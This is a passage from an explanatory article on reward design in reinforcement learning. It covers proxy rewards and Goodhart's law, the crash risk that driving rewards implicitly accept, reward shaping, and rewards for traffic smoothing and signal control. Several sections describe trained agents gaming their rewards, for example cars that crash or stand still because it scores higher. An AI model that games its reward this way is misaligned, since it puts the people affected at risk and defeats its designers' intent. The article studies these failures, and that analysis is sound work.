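| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In the traffic task, the occupancy penalty changed a disastrous result into one better than human-like driving and closed about five-sixths of the gap to training on the true reward. The simpler penalty on actions did nearly as well in traffic. It failed in the glucose task, where giving slightly less insulin each time hardly changes any single action but eventually takes the patient far outside the healthy range. In the epidemic task, both penalties prevented the worst outcomes, but neither came close to the result of training on the true reward.

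These results use the best strength for each type of penalty, which the researchers identified using the true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that a designer could not do this. They also found that policies trained by the original method still reached situations the base policy never visits, where the correlation provides no guarantee. This happened because the program had estimated the distance poorly, and training the estimator for longer reduced the problem. Their own method, which optimizes for the worst true reward consistent with a given r, still needs a value for r, and they say there is no principled way to choose the best one. They settled on 0.3 for traffic after trying several values.

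### Which errors do the damage

The size of a proxy's errors is a poor guide to the harm they do. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small numerical example with two proxies that each have a largest error of 0.9. The starting policy has a true reward of 0.31. One proxy overrates poor outputs that the policy rarely produces, and optimising it first raises the true reward to about 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40. The other overrates a poor output that is already common, and optimising it lowers the true reward from the start.

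Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain part of this for policy gradient methods, the usual way of training language models by reinforcement learning. Each update changes an output's probability partly in proportion to how often the policy already produces it, so reward errors on rare outputs have little effect at first. The longer training lasts, the rarer an output has to be for this to be guaranteed, which fits the delayed fall in the numerical example.

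Some errors in the proxy even help training. If the policy frequently produces a mediocre output, that output can become more and more probable and stall learning. A proxy that wrongly gives it a low score helps the policy move on to better outputs. Shang and colleagues proved this for a simplified policy responding to a single prompt. They also used the idea to build a test of reward models for real language models. The test usually predicted the outcome of training better than ranking accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak.

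A small error in the proxy can also lead to a policy that fails at the true task. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a task in which reaching a goal gives a reward of M, after which the agent spends a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy is the same as the true reward, except that it also gives M/20 for every step spent at a stepping stone on the way. If the wait lasts 1,000 steps, going for the goal yields about M/1,000 per step. Staying at the stepping stone yields 50 times as much, so the best policy for the proxy never reaches the goal. Designers who use reward shaping run this risk because they reward progress toward the goal.

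In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that whether raising a measure helps or harms the goal depends on how common extreme gaps between the two are. When very large gaps are relatively common, pushing the measure up can harm the goal, not just stop helping it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the gap is independent of the goal, which makes the rule more complicated. In one case, where large gaps tend to come with low values of the goal, making extreme gaps rarer causes the goal to fall faster.

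### How far to push

If a proxy helps at first and harms later, an obvious remedy is to stop training before the harm begins, and Karwowski and colleagues worked out when to do so. They treat the two rewards as directions and measure the angle between them. Training moves in the direction of the proxy until it reaches a limit on what any policy can do, then moves along that limit, which may lower the true reward. A designer who knows the largest possible angle can stop before any true reward within that angle starts to fall. In the researchers' experiments, this prevented every drop but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee no longer holds if the real angle is larger than the designer assumed.

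Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a similar argument about extremely capable agents in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed reward based only on outcomes is safe for such an agent only if the reward contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. An agent that optimises less can do better than one that knows nothing, even if its proxy contains little information. They call this result Goldilocks' Law.

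Marklund and colleagues' main theorem assumes that learning how people value one outcome reveals nothing about how they value any other. Real preferences are related, since somebody who objects to a crash at one junction will object to a crash at the next. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but they still treat the groups as unrelated. They also acknowledge that most known reward hacking is benign and that designers can usually patch a failure once they have found it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

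To use these guarantees, a designer needs to know the true reward's angle to the proxy, its correlation with the proxy, or which attributes the proxy leaves out. Experts could estimate the correlation by scoring a sample of ordinary drives, but average speed would have passed that check in the merging task. The same reward can lead to merging on a quiet road and a blocked ramp on a busy one, so the designer has to judge it together with the road, the traffic and the policies the program can learn.

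## How much crash risk driving rewards accept

The weights in a driving reward determine how much crash risk is acceptable. In the intersection task, one collision cancels the arrival reward from ten crossings. A designer who chose that penalty because the car learned well with it has still decided how much risk to accept for a crossing, even without meaning to.

Knox and colleagues give a way to work out this price on paper, before anybody trains a car.

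### The break-even crash rate

The method compares three drives. In one, the car reaches its destination. In another, it drives well until it crashes halfway. In the last, it stays parked. Nearly everyone would rank arriving above staying parked, and staying parked above crashing. Now suppose a car arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes. On average, driving scores the same as staying parked when

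G(idle) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

which gives

p = [G(idle) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)]

A car that arrives more often than this scores better by driving. Dividing p by 1 − p gives the number of successful trips per crash at the break-even point, which is easier to picture:

p / (1 − p) = [G(idle) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(idle)]

The numerator is the reward lost by crashing instead of staying parked, and the denominator is the reward gained by a successful trip. The crash comes halfway along a route, so the car covers p/(1 − p) + 0.5 route lengths for every crash.

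In the simplest case, the reward is +1 for success, −1 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. Driving then scores the same on average as staying parked when p is 0.5, or one successful trip per crash. On a 10 km route, the car covers 10 km on the successful trip and 5 km on the one that ends in a crash, so the reward accepts one crash per 15 km.

Suppose a regulator wanted no more than one crash per 500,000 km. That is 50,000 trips on a 10 km route, so the crash penalty has to be about 50,000 times the value of a trip. With a reward of 1 per trip, a penalty of −100 puts the break-even point at only about 1,000 km per crash.

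In the intersection task, the three returns are 0.8, −10.1 and −1, so p is about 0.83, or five successful crossings per crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so this is equivalent to one crash per 110 metres.

The crash penalty also affects how a car drives once it is moving. A risky manoeuvre raises the expected return if its gain is larger than the extra crash probability multiplied by G(success) − G(crash). If a successful trip earns +1 and a crash earns −1, a manoeuvre that saves time worth 1% of the success reward breaks even at one extra crash in 200 trips. With a crash penalty of 50,000, the same manoeuvre breaks even at one extra crash in about five million trips.

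### What older driving rewards accepted

Knox and colleagues applied the test in their survey of 19 papers. The survey's final version appeared in 2022, but the ten papers they studied most closely date from 2017 to 2020, so the results may not describe the field today. They could estimate all three returns for nine of the ten.

Under seven of the nine reward functions, a drive that ended in a crash scored higher than staying parked. One gave 1 point per metre and weighted collision damage at 0.00002, so a car that crashed halfway along a 1 km route finished with about 501 points, while a parked car had 0. Another added the car's speed in km/h to its score every tenth of a second and deducted 100 for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian. At 60 km/h, the car regained those 100 points in a sixth of a second. A third penalised a stationary car so heavily for missing its target speed that staying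 parked scored about −3,700, compared with 175 for the drive that crashed.

These seven rewards have no break-even point, because driving scores higher than staying parked even if every trip ends in a crash. Of the other two, the intersection reward breaks even at one crash per 110 metres, and a reward for driving through crowds breaks even at about one per kilometre. Knox and colleagues compared these figures with police-reported crashes in the United States. Their rounded figures imply about one crash per 2,000 km for a legally drunk 16- to 17-year-old and one per 75,000 km for a sober one. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for the drunk teenager.

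These estimates are rough. Where a paper did not give a route length, Knox and colleagues usually assumed 1 km. One of the nine tasks was a racing game, to which road-safety standards do not apply, and a simulator counts bumps that nobody would report to the police. The strictest reward also looks worse than it might because its crash penalty grows with the square of the speed, and the car was moving through a crowd at only about 1.4 m/s. A crash at 10 m/s, with the rest of the calculation unchanged, would raise its break-even point to about 45 km, which is still far less than the distance a drunk teenager drives between crashes.

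A trained car may crash less often than a poor break-even rate suggests. Under the per-metre reward, arriving scores 1,003 and crashing scores 501, so a program scores higher by avoiding a crash if it can do so without losing time or distance. The problem arises when avoiding the crash means losing either one.

The test is one of eight sanity checks that Knox and colleagues propose. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing any of the other four is only a warning.

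| Check | Sign of trouble | In the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, with no guarantee that this leaves the best policy unchanged | 13 of 19 used shaping |
| 2. Wrong order | The reward ranks two drives the opposite way from nearly everyone | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Wrong risk tolerance | The break-even point allows more risk than people would | All 9 |
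| 4. Learnable loopholes | Trained policies behave badly in a way that earns reward | One racing car kept to the centre of the track |
| 5. Missing attributes | The reward leaves out an outcome that matters | For example, the passenger's experience |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | For example, a crash penalty and repair costs |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Designers adjusted the reward until the trained car looked right | All 8 research groups that described their process |
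| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits the end conditions, discount factor or step length | 9 of 10 |

### The same test on recent rewards

Driving research has changed a good deal since 2020, but its crash penalties are still small. The break-even figures below are calculated from the reward values in papers from 2025 and 2026. The papers do not report these figures themselves.

*CorrectionPlanner* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses almost exactly the same reward as the simple example above. A run without a collision earns a reward equal to the car's progress relative to a recorded expert drive, capped at 1. A run with a collision earns −1, and a car that stays put gets 0.

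In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) train one set of cars on a simple reward and another on a more complex one. Both rewards add 1 for reaching the goal. A crash at v metres per second subtracts 0.5 + 0.1v in the simple version and 3 + 0.1v in the complex one.

*Beyond Policy Support* (Selim, Cipriani and Johansson, 2026) presents a system that plans in 3.2-second windows and was tested on a full-size truck on a snow-covered test track. A collision sets the return for the window to −5, whereas perfect progress earns about 27.5 after discounting if each of the 32 steps can earn at most about 1.

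| Reward | Success | Parked | Crash | Successful runs per crash at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Distelzweig and colleagues, simple, at 10 m/s | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Distelzweig and colleagues, complex, at 10 m/s | about 1 | about 0 | about −4 | about 4 |
| Selim and colleagues, one window | up to 27.5 | 0 | −5 | about 0.2 |

The last row leaves out the reward the truck could have earned after the window if it hadn't crashed. Suppose the truck would drive perfectly from then on. Waiting for one window and then driving returns about 72.5, driving now and arriving safely at the next window returns about 100, and crashing returns −5. The break-even value of p is then (72.5 + 5) / (100 + 5), or 0.74. Even with the lost future reward included, under this reward it would be worth accepting up to a 26% risk of a crash to avoid a 3.2-second wait.

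Other recent rewards have similar proportions. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 for arriving and deducts 50 for a collision. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Both also use smaller rewards along the way, which would shift the break-even point. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 for reaching the goal and deducts 0.75 for a collision, after which the run continues. A car that hits another vehicle once and still arrives gets 0.25, which is more than it would get by staying put.

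Whether a crash ends the run can matter as much as the crash penalty. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) give a reward of 0.25 for each waypoint and randomise the crash penalty to create different kinds of driver in the simulator. At 10 m/s, a mid-range penalty cancels the reward from four waypoints. The car can keep collecting waypoints after a crash unless its penalty is above that level, in which case the crash also ends the run and the car loses all remaining waypoint rewards. In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) report that their cars still had few collisions when trained with no crash penalty, which they attribute to a reward that uses vision-language models to recognise danger early. But a collision still ended the run, so a car that crashed lost any reward it could have earned afterwards.

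The table is a poor forecast of crashes on the road because it covers research systems, not the robotaxis that now carry passengers. The windows are also short, and a truck that waits for three seconds can still complete its trip, so a rate per window is a poor guide to the rate per journey. Several of the policies also start from human driving. Guo and colleagues first train their planner to imitate recorded drives and then penalise it for departing from them. Selim and colleagues keep theirs close to recorded driving in a similar way, so neither planner has to learn to avoid crashes from its reward alone.

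Some systems also have a separate safety layer. Guo and colleagues add a learned collision detector that rejects dangerous moves before the car makes them. In tests on recorded Waymo traffic, the detector cut the collision rate from 2.20% to 1.68%. Distelzweig and colleagues let a rule-based planner drive whenever it can find an acceptable path, and use the learned policy only when it cannot. In one set of difficult scenarios, the share of runs with an at-fault collision fell from 4.0% to 0.8%.

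Distelzweig and colleagues also varied the crash penalty. They trained a single network that takes the reward weights as an input, so they could change the weights without retraining. When they cut the fixed part of the penalty from 3 to 0.3, at-fault collisions rose from 3.7% to 4.9%. At the car's average speed of about 9 m/s, this cut raises the break-even crash rate from about 20% to about 45%. The car crashed far less often than the break-even rate under both penalties, and collisions rose by only about a third even though the break-even rate more than doubled.

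The crash penalty therefore matters, but unfamiliar traffic made a much bigger difference in this experiment. Cars trained on the same simple reward caused collisions in 0.5% of runs among copies of themselves and in 21.2% of runs among vehicles that replayed recorded human drives without reacting to other cars.

A low crash penalty can still conflict with what designers say they want. Compared with plain imitation, the full system of Guo and colleagues reduced collisions from 2.34% to 1.68% and progress from 95.8% to 94.2%. They call this trade-off acceptable because safety should come before small gains in efficiency, but their reward does not reflect that priority. The penalty for a crash equals the reward for about two trips, so avoiding 0.66 crashes per 100 runs adds about 1.3 trips' worth of reward, slightly less than the 1.5 trips' worth lost through reduced progress.

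### Why designers keep the penalty low

Raising the crash penalty to 50,000 teaches the program to stand still, because a beginner crashes often. If it crashes on half its trips, driving returns about −25,000 on average, while standing still returns 0. Even a car that crashes once in 1,000 trips averages −49, so by the designer's standard it is too dangerous to drive. But a program that never moves gets no practice and cannot become safer.

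A large crash penalty is easier to use when the car can't easily avoid it by standing still. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) suggests a value "like -3000" for a car that has to keep its distance from the vehicles in front and behind. The reward depends on the gaps to those vehicles, and a stopped car could still be hit from behind.

Some designers instead reward the car for moving or penalize it for waiting. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets a base penalty of 5 for a collision, another 5 for ending the run and 3.5 for unnecessary idling. If the idling penalty applies at every step, three steps of idling add up to more than the two crash penalties combined. Penalizing idling lowers G(idle), so the break-even point allows more crash risk. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024)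 note in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that a car stuck behind an obstacle may get a higher return by driving into it than by waiting, because the penalty for waiting keeps growing while the penalty for the crash is fixed.

Knox and colleagues suggest keeping the correct penalty in the true reward and solving the learning problem separately. A designer can begin with a policy that already drives reasonably well, as many of the recent systems do, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. The final stage of the increase tests the car, because one that is still not good enough will stop driving when the full penalty applies. A designer who stops the increase early to keep the car moving is again accepting the extra crashes.

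### Shaping that leaves the ranking unchanged

Reward shaping is the other common way to help a beginner, and Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of their 19 papers. Designers rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, passing other vehicles or steering straight, and penalised them for changing lanes. The behaviour this encourages is usually a sign of good driving, but there are exceptions. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 papers closely, and none of the eight explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe.

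There is a safe way to do it. Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 paper, which explained the circling bicycle, showed that a designer can add a bonus of the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

without changing which policies are best. Here s is the situation before a step, s′ is the situation after it and γ is the discount factor. Φ, called the potential, is any score the designer likes for how promising a situation is. The car earns the bonus when it moves to a more promising situation and pays it back when it returns.

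The guarantee comes from adding up the bonuses over a run of T steps. Each Φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything in the middle cancels and leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets Φ to zero wherever a run ends, only −Φ(s₀) is left. That term depends only on where the car started, so it cannot favour one policy over another.

Designers can easily forget to set Φ to zero at the end of an episode, and this mistake can produce the fault that Knox and colleagues found in seven rewards. Suppose the true reward is 1 for arriving, −1 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. To help an agent that is still learning to drive a 10 km route, the designer adds 1 undiscounted point per kilometre.

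| Drive | True reward | With a plain bonus | With a safe bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives | 1 | 1 + 10 = 11 | 1 + 10 − 10 = 1 |
| Crashes halfway | −1 | −1 + 5 = 4 | −1 + 5 − 5 = −1 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the plain bonus, the car keeps 5 points for the distance it covered before the crash, which is enough to make crashing score higher than staying parked. The safe bonus also gives the car points for progress, but takes them back when the run ends. It still helps a beginner, because the car learns early that moving along the route is promising.

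The same method works for lane-keeping. If a car loses a point for every moment it spends away from the centre, it loses more points the longer it takes to steer round a pedestrian. If the designer instead makes distance from the centre part of Φ, the car loses reward when it leaves the centre and regains the same amount when it returns, apart from a small difference due to discounting. Safe shaping cannot correct a bad true reward. If the true reward's penalty for a crash equals the reward for one trip, the best policy will accept the same crash risk with shaping as without it.

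### Money, limits and rankings

The weights are hard to choose partly because the terms have no common unit. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that the effect of a crash penalty depends on the size of every other term. They also note that a flat penalty penalizes a slow bump as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed.

Knox and colleagues propose using money as the common unit. The reward for a drive would be the expected net gain to everyone it affects, and its terms could be added without weights. Deaths could be included using the value of a statistical life, which the US Department of Transportation put at $11.6 million in 2020. This figure is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not on the worth of a particular person. If each of a million people would pay $11.60 to lower their own chance of dying by one in a million, together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent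 one expected death.

In the break-even test, a trip with a net value of $10 would then justify one death per 1.16 million trips, or one per 11.6 million km on a 10 km route. People can understand and debate that number more easily than a weight of 0.00002. But adding all the benefits and risks together hides the fact that the passenger gets most of the benefit while pedestrians share the risk. Willingness to pay also depends on how much money people have.

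Other terms are harder to convert into money. A traffic offence can lead to a fine, time in court or a prison sentence, and it also uses police and court resources. Even progress is hard to value. A taxi that always stops halfway and a taxi that cancels half its trips make the same average progress, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second. They knew of no driving research that had used money as the objective.

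Another approach takes crashes out of the sum and sets a limit on them. The program maximises progress and comfort, subject to

P(crash) ≤ d

where d might be one in 50,000 trips. No amount of progress can then buy a higher crash rate. Many algorithms enforce such a limit by charging a penalty for each crash and raising it until the policy complies, so the price is still there, but the algorithm finds it. The designer has to choose d instead. Once the car is within the limit, making it safer still earns nothing.

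Checking a strict limit also takes a lot of driving. To be 95% confident that a car crashes less than once per 500,000 km, a tester needs about 1.5 million km without a crash. A designer can instead forbid individual actions that look dangerous, but how well this works depends on how accurately those actions are detected. At a cautious setting, the collision detector built by Guo and colleagues caught 93% of coming collisions, but about four in five of its warnings were false. Switching from their preferred setting to this one reduced collisions from 1.68% to 1.47%, but also reduced progress from 94% to 78%. At a more relaxed setting, most warnings were right, but the detector missed about 70% of collisions and typically gave only about a second's notice.

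Huang and colleagues multiply the terms for speed, lane position, heading and stability instead of adding them. If one term is close to zero, the product is too, so a car cannot make up for leaving its lane by keeping to the right speed. They argue that this prevents a form of reward hacking. It also makes a car that swerves to avoid a child lose nearly all its reward while it is out of position. The crash penalty is still a separate number that someone has to choose.

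The last alternative is to rank the objectives. The designer might put avoiding collisions first, obeying the law second and comfort third, and compare two policies on a lower objective only if they tie on all the higher ones. Many people talk about safety this way, and the designer doesn't have to decide how much travel time an injury is worth. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) arranges its reward in levels and adds a measure of risk based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for how much room a car needs to avoid a crash. The weight on collisions and other events that end an episode was still tuned by experiment.

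Strictly ranking collision avoidance above progress tends to keep the car parked, because any trip carries some risk of a collision and a parked car carries almost none. To make the car move, the designer has to decide how small a difference in collision risk counts as a tie, which still means choosing an acceptable crash rate.

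## Traffic control: what is measured and who is counted

When a program manages traffic instead of driving one car, the people who gain and the people who lose are often in different vehicles or on foot. The designer has to decide how much each of them counts in the reward, and can include only people whom the sensors or the simulator measure.

### Stop-and-go waves

Heavy traffic can come to a halt without a crash or a lane closure. One driver slows a little, the next reacts late and brakes harder, and a few dozen cars back somebody stops. This wave of braking moves backwards along the road, and every car burns extra fuel accelerating out of it. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes an experiment in which people drove round a ring-shaped track and a stable wave formed after about 90 seconds. Putting a single car under computer control cut fuel use by 43% and heavy braking by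 98%.

A ring has no on-ramps, no second lane and no drivers waiting to join. In November 2022, the CIRCLES Consortium, a group of four American universities working with Nissan and the Tennessee Department of Transportation, tried the idea on an open highway, Interstate 24 near Nashville. According to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*, the test used 100 specially equipped Nissan Rogues.

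### A reward for smoothing traffic

Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe one of the controllers that came out of the project. They trained it in a one-lane simulator. A car at the front replays a drive recorded on Interstate 24, the controlled car follows it, and 24 simulated human drivers follow the controlled car. The simulated drivers use the Intelligent Driver Model, with settings that make waves grow at speeds below 18 m/s. The controller observes its own speed, the speed and distance of the car ahead, and a delayed estimate of traffic speeds up to a kilometre down the road. It outputs an acceleration. At each step it receives

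r = −0.06 Ē − 0.02 a² − 0.6 G − 0.005 h/v

Ē is the average rate at which the 25 vehicles burn fuel, a is the controlled car's acceleration, v is its speed and h is its gap to the car ahead in metres. G is 1 if h is outside an allowed range and 0 otherwise.

| Term | Purpose | Example of its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 × fuel rate | Save fuel for the following cars as well as the controlled one | Depends on the fuel model |
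| 0.02 × acceleration squared | Comfort, and a further push towards saving fuel | 0.18 for braking at 3 m/s² |
| 0.6 if the gap is out of range | Keep a reasonable distance | 0.6 |
| 0.005 × gap in seconds | Discourage large gaps within the range | 0.02 for a four-second gap |

If the reward had only the first two terms, the best policy would be to stop. The fuel penalty is based on fuel burned per second, and a training run lasts 50 seconds however far the car gets. A stationary car burns little fuel and doesn't accelerate, and on a single lane the 24 cars behind it have to stop too. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, the team's longer account of the project, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) call stopping the "degenerate energy-optimal solution".

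The last term does not penalise standing still, because it switches off when the car's speed is 1 m/s or less. With the car ahead 100 metres away, driving at 1.25 m/s incurs a penalty of 0.4 per step, while standing still incurs none. The range penalty therefore has to discourage standing still. It applies when the gap exceeds 120 metres, or six seconds of travel if that is longer. If the car ahead pulls away at 10 m/s from a gap of 10 metres, a stationary car is out of range after 11 seconds and then loses 0.6 at every step.

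Lichtlé and colleagues did not rely on the reward alone. Two hard overrides replace the learned controller's output, whatever it has learned:

- If the gap exceeds the maximum, the car accelerates at 1.5 m/s².
- If the estimated time to a collision falls to six seconds or less, the car brakes at 3 m/s². This rule takes priority over the other.

The collision estimate uses a deliberately high speed for the controlled car. When that car follows another and both travel at 30 m/s, the gap between them stays constant, so an estimate based on their actual speeds would never trigger the brake, even if they were a metre apart. The formula instead uses 35 m/s for the controlled car, which makes the minimum gap 30 metres.

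The overrides rule out the two worst strategies, parking and tailgating, but the reward still determines how the car drives between those extremes. A car that always stayed 119 metres behind the one in front would never trigger the gap-closing rule. The limits are also design choices, and Jang and colleagues describe the 120-metre limit as an arbitrary large value.

### Whose fuel the reward counts

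The team reached this reward by trial and error, and Jang and colleagues list the earlier failures. The first version penalised only the controlled car's own fuel use and acceleration. In simulation, the cars crashed to avoid penalties, presumably because a crash ended the run. They also opened up very large gaps.

The second version of the reward gave a point for every step and penalised gaps outside the range, but the crashes continued. Most controllers made fuel economy worse, and even when the controlled car saved fuel, there was no saving across the traffic as a whole.

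In the third version, the team replaced the controlled car's fuel use in the reward with that of the whole group of 25. The crashes stopped, and fuel economy improved by 20% for the traffic and 27% for the controlled car. The team had also lengthened the horizon and let the policy observe the leader's earlier speeds, so these improvements can't all be attributed to the wider fuel term. But a policy seems unlikely to have learned to help the cars behind while nothing in its reward depended on them. This version still kept the largest gap the override allowed. The fourth version added a small penalty on the gap, which reduced it.

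Even the improved reward has no term for throughput, the number of vehicles that pass a point in an hour, and it doesn't count anyone more than 24 cars back. Lichtlé and colleagues tested the controller on 200 simulated vehicles, 4% of them controlled, with drivers free to change lanes. On the recording with the most pronounced waves, they report an energy saving of over 15% with a 5% loss of throughput. That saving is based on a 15.4% rise in miles per gallon, which means about 13% less fuel for the same distance. On a mostly free-flowing recording, the rise was 6.1%.

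If 2,000 cars an hour want to use a lane that could just carry them, a 5% loss of throughput leaves 100 more cars waiting at the end of each hour. The reward omits their delay and the fuel they burn, which is an error of scope if the aim is to save fuel on the whole road. Lichtlé and colleagues found that allowing larger gaps saved more fuel and usually reduced throughput further, so setting the limit at 120 metres also meant trading off the interests of drivers close behind against those of drivers still trying to get onto the road.

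### The controller on the highway

The controller that drove on Interstate 24 was a different one. The acceleration-based controller would have worked on only a few of the available cars, so the team trained another that operates a car's factory-fitted adaptive cruise control. It chooses a maximum speed and one of three following distances, of about 1.2, 1.5 and 2 seconds. Its reward, as Jang and colleagues give it, is

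r = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v_target)² − c₃Ē − c₄G

A penalty for departing from a target speed replaces the penalty for long time gaps. A central server calculates the target speed from live traffic data.

The deployed controller combines two versions. In simulated free-flowing traffic, the version for congestion raised fuel economy from 36.9 to 49.2 miles per gallon, but by driving at 52 mph while ordinary traffic drove at 72. The team used it only below 60 mph and trained the second version for higher speeds. In free flow, the combination kept up with traffic and saved no fuel. In a simulated wave, it raised fuel economy from 37.9 to 46.0 miles per gallon and throughput by 1.7%, so smoothing traffic does not always reduce throughput.

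On the road, the team limited the controller's speed setting to between 20 and 73 mph, and to no more than 15 mph below or 5 mph above the car's recent average. The factory system still braked for the car ahead. The learned controller therefore could not command a stop, so it could no longer use the strategy that the overrides guarded against in the simulator.

The field results suggest that the controlled cars helped, but the size of the effect is hard to estimate. Nobody knows how the traffic would have moved without them, and conditions varied too much from day to day for a direct comparison. Jang and colleagues instead used three mornings of data to compare vehicles by their distance behind the nearest active controlled car. Speeds varied less and the estimated fuel rate was lower close behind a controlled car. In slow traffic during one hour on the Friday, a measure of the spread in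 speed and acceleration was 10.2 within 300 metres of a controlled car and 14.4 between 300 and 600 metres.

They call these findings preliminary, and the fuel result is particularly hard to interpret because vehicles close behind a controlled car also drove more slowly on average. A slower car tends to burn less fuel per second, but not necessarily less per mile. The server that supplied target speeds was offline for about ten minutes on the Wednesday and slow or unresponsive on the Thursday. The fleet was also less uniform than the announcement suggests. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) calls it heterogeneous, and Jang and colleagues mention a group of Toyotas that ran a different controller.

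The 276 cameras along 4.2 miles of the highway recorded about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning, but the average track lasted 18 seconds and covered 311 metres. Tracks that short are good for measuring how smoothly cars drive but poor for measuring how long journeys take. A driver held up before reaching the cameras does not appear at all. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) constructs complete trips from the same camera data by sending a virtual vehicle through the recorded traffic every four seconds. This solves the problem of short tracks, but the trips still cover only those 4.2 miles.

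The highway has since also become a test site for learned variable speed limits. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) uses the cameras to assess how well the system warns drivers of what lies ahead.

### A main road and a side street

The conflict between road users is easier to see at a traffic light, where a green light for some means a red light for others. Signal control usually aims to shorten everybody's journey, but *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (2019) explains that travel time is hard to use as a reward, so designers use proxies such as queue length, waiting time and throughput.

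Suppose a main road carries 1,440 cars an hour and a side street carries 60. Each time the side street gets a green light, the main road gets a red light for 12 seconds. About five main-road cars stop, and the queue takes another 8 seconds to clear, so main-road cars wait a total of 48 seconds. A side-street car waits half the interval between its green lights on average, and the whole interval at worst.

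| Side street gets a green | Mean wait, main road | Mean wait, side street | Longest wait | Mean wait, all cars | Cars through per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 seconds | 4 s | 15 s | 30 s | 4.4 s | 1,500 |
| Every minute | 2 s | 30 s | 1 min | 3.1 s | 1,500 |
| Every 5 minutes | 0.4 s | 150 s | 5 min | 6.4 s | 1,500 |
| Never | 0 s | 30 min and rising | 1 hour | 72 s | 1,440 |

A reward for throughput gives the first three plans the same score, so a controller trained on it might leave the side street waiting for 30 seconds or for five minutes. A reward for low average delay ranks the one-minute plan highest. Queue length gives the same ranking, because adding up the number of waiting cars second by second gives the total time they wait. A reward based on the longest wait ranks the 30-second plan highest, although its average delay is 1.3 seconds longer than the one-minute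 plan's.

If only six cars an hour use the side street, the interval that minimises average delay rises from 76 seconds to four minutes. Each car still has the same weight, but there are fewer side-street cars to weigh against the main-road traffic, so each of them waits longer.

The differences between the rewards grow at rush hour. If the main-road queue never clears and one car a second can get through on green, every interruption holds back 12 main-road cars to release perhaps three from the side street. While this lasts, throughput, total queue and average delay are all best if the side street never gets a green. Of the four rewards, only the one based on the longest wait prevents this.

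A learned controller does not always find the policy that its reward ranks highest. In *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020) trained controllers on a simulation of a real junction in Greater Manchester, using 3.5 months of sensor data to set the traffic levels. At 1,714 vehicles an hour, the average wait was 6.2 seconds under a reward for average speed, 6.6 for queue length, 6.8 for delay and 28.0 for throughput. A conventional controller that extends the green when it detects vehicles averaged 8.7 seconds. The throughput reward probably did badly because the number of cars released depends on the length of the last green, which makes the reward confusing to learn from.

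Average speed, the reward that led to a blocked on-ramp in the merging task, performed best at this junction. The side roads here carry considerable traffic, so holding it back lowers the average. One car waiting on a very quiet street would lower it much less, so the Manchester result is not evidence that a controller trained on this reward would give that car a green light.

### Pedestrians and the choice of reward

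That first Manchester study left pedestrians out. The real junction has a stage in which all pedestrians can cross, but the researchers removed it from the controller's options to make their results comparable with earlier work. The controller therefore could not have learned to let pedestrians cross, whatever reward the researchers chose.

Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton (2020) put the crossing stage back and compared 30 rewards in *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control*. They trained ten controllers on each reward and kept the best one. The table gives average waits at the same traffic level.

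| Reward or rule | Vehicles | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Delay, equal weights | 6.4 s | 850 s |
| Delay, 95% of the weight on pedestrians | 7.9 s | 26 s |
| Queue length | 7.9 s | 16 s |
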